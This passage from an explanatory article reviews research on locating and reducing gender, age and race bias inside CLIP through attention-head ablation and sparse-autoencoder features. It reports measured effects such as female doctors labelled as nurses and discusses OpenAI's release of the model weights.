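The average over all occupations is a better guide to ordinary use than the large gains for the ten worst occupations. On that average, a simpler method that only adjusts the text vectors did slightly better for the two larger models. Switching off heads contributed less than strengthening the useful directions, so much of the improvement may come from making CLIP better at recognizing occupations rather than from removing gender.

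Yeo and colleagues also tested the effect of switching off the heads alone. They had CLIP search FairFace for people matching words such as "criminal" and "friendly", and measured the imbalance between men and women among the top 1,000 faces. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of

(share of the more common gender) / 0.5

which they multiplied by 100, so equal numbers of men and women give 0. For ViT-B/16 it fell from 31.3 to 16.8. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a change from about 68% of one gender to about 59%. The reductions were much smaller for ViT-L/14, from 30.1 to 26.2, and ViT-H/14, from 13.3 to 12.0.

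#### Doctors, nurses and one attention head

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used real photographs of people in 42 occupations to study a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data. The model correctly classified 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses.

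To find the heads responsible, the researchers averaged each head's output over all the photographs of an occupation. They compared the result with CLIP's text vectors for the occupation and for descriptions such as "female person". A head whose output specifically matched one gender was a candidate. This led them to four heads in the last three layers.

Bias was measured with Cramér's V, which is 0 if CLIP's answers have the same distribution for men and women. Suppose CLIP labels 60 of 100 male doctors and 40 of 100 female doctors as doctors, and the rest as nurses. If gender made no difference, 50 men and 50 women would get each label. Each of these four counts is off by 10, so the chi-squared statistic is 4 × 10²/50 = 8. Dividing by the 200 people and taking the square root gives V = 0.2.

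Replacing the output of the four heads with its average reduced the mean V across occupations with significant gender bias by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, while overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers produced no change in V on average. The researchers chose their selection thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations on the same images, which favours their result. However, the drop is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random tests, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain all of it.

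The effect on doctors was much larger. The share of female doctors that CLIP classified correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the reduction in bias. CLIP still labelled 55.3% of female doctors as nurses. Accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the heads had also helped CLIP correctly classify nurses who fitted the stereotype.

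The same approach did not work for age. CLIP recognized 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and switching off three candidate heads did not change the figure for older guards. The dataset had only 29 older guards, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. One of the three heads was the one that mattered most for doctors, and switching it off alone slightly increased the age bias for guards. This illustrates the risk, raised in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, that reducing one bias can increase another. Yasser and colleagues recommend their method for diagnosing bias, not for removing it.

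#### Features instead of heads

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used sparse autoencoders to look for units smaller than attention heads. They call these units "social neurons", although they are features learned by the autoencoder, not neurons of CLIP. A feature qualifies if it is active for at least 90% of the examples from one group and less than 90% from every other group. For each group, the researchers set the qualifying feature with the highest average activation to zero. Choosing the features requires labels for gender or race, although training the autoencoder does not.

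An and colleagues' method reduces the imbalance between men and women in search results for occupations, but whether it works better on CLIP's text encoder or its image encoder depends on the model. In ViT-B/16, editing the text encoder lowered MaxSkew, a measure of this imbalance, from 33.5 to 16.2, while editing the image encoder lowered it to 21.5. In ViT-L/14-336, editing the image encoder lowered it from 31.5 to 20.4, while editing the text encoder lowered it only to 27.6. For searches about activities, editing the text encoder of this larger model raised MaxSkew from 23.2 to 26.9.

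An and colleagues also tried a method that selects CLIP's own neurons in ViT-L/14-336. Editing features of the image encoder did better on all four kinds of search they tested, scoring 20.4 against 23.5 for occupations, where lower is better. This would be expected if individual neurons mix gender with other information. Locating a bias makes an edit easier to understand, but a method that adjusts the vectors for each search without identifying any component scored 10.2 for occupations in ViT-B/16, lower than any version of the feature method.

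Further training is another option, with mixed results. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier study of CLIP on medical data. Training CLIP further on these data improved its accuracy for groups defined by race, gender and ethnicity, but did not necessarily improve two measures of unequal treatment. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

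### Releasing the models

When OpenAI described the troubling neurons in March 2021, it also published the weights of two convolutional versions of CLIP, RN50x4 and RN101. It hoped outside researchers would use the weights and the Microscope to find more problems. OpenAI said it had not yet decided whether or how to release the large versions. It expected the biases to persist whether people trained CLIP further or used it as it was.

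Larger versions of CLIP did become available. An and colleagues, none of whom worked at OpenAI, could edit the internal activations of one of them, ViT-L/14-336. LLaVA uses this model as its image encoder, so biases in it can affect systems that OpenAI did not build and cannot correct.
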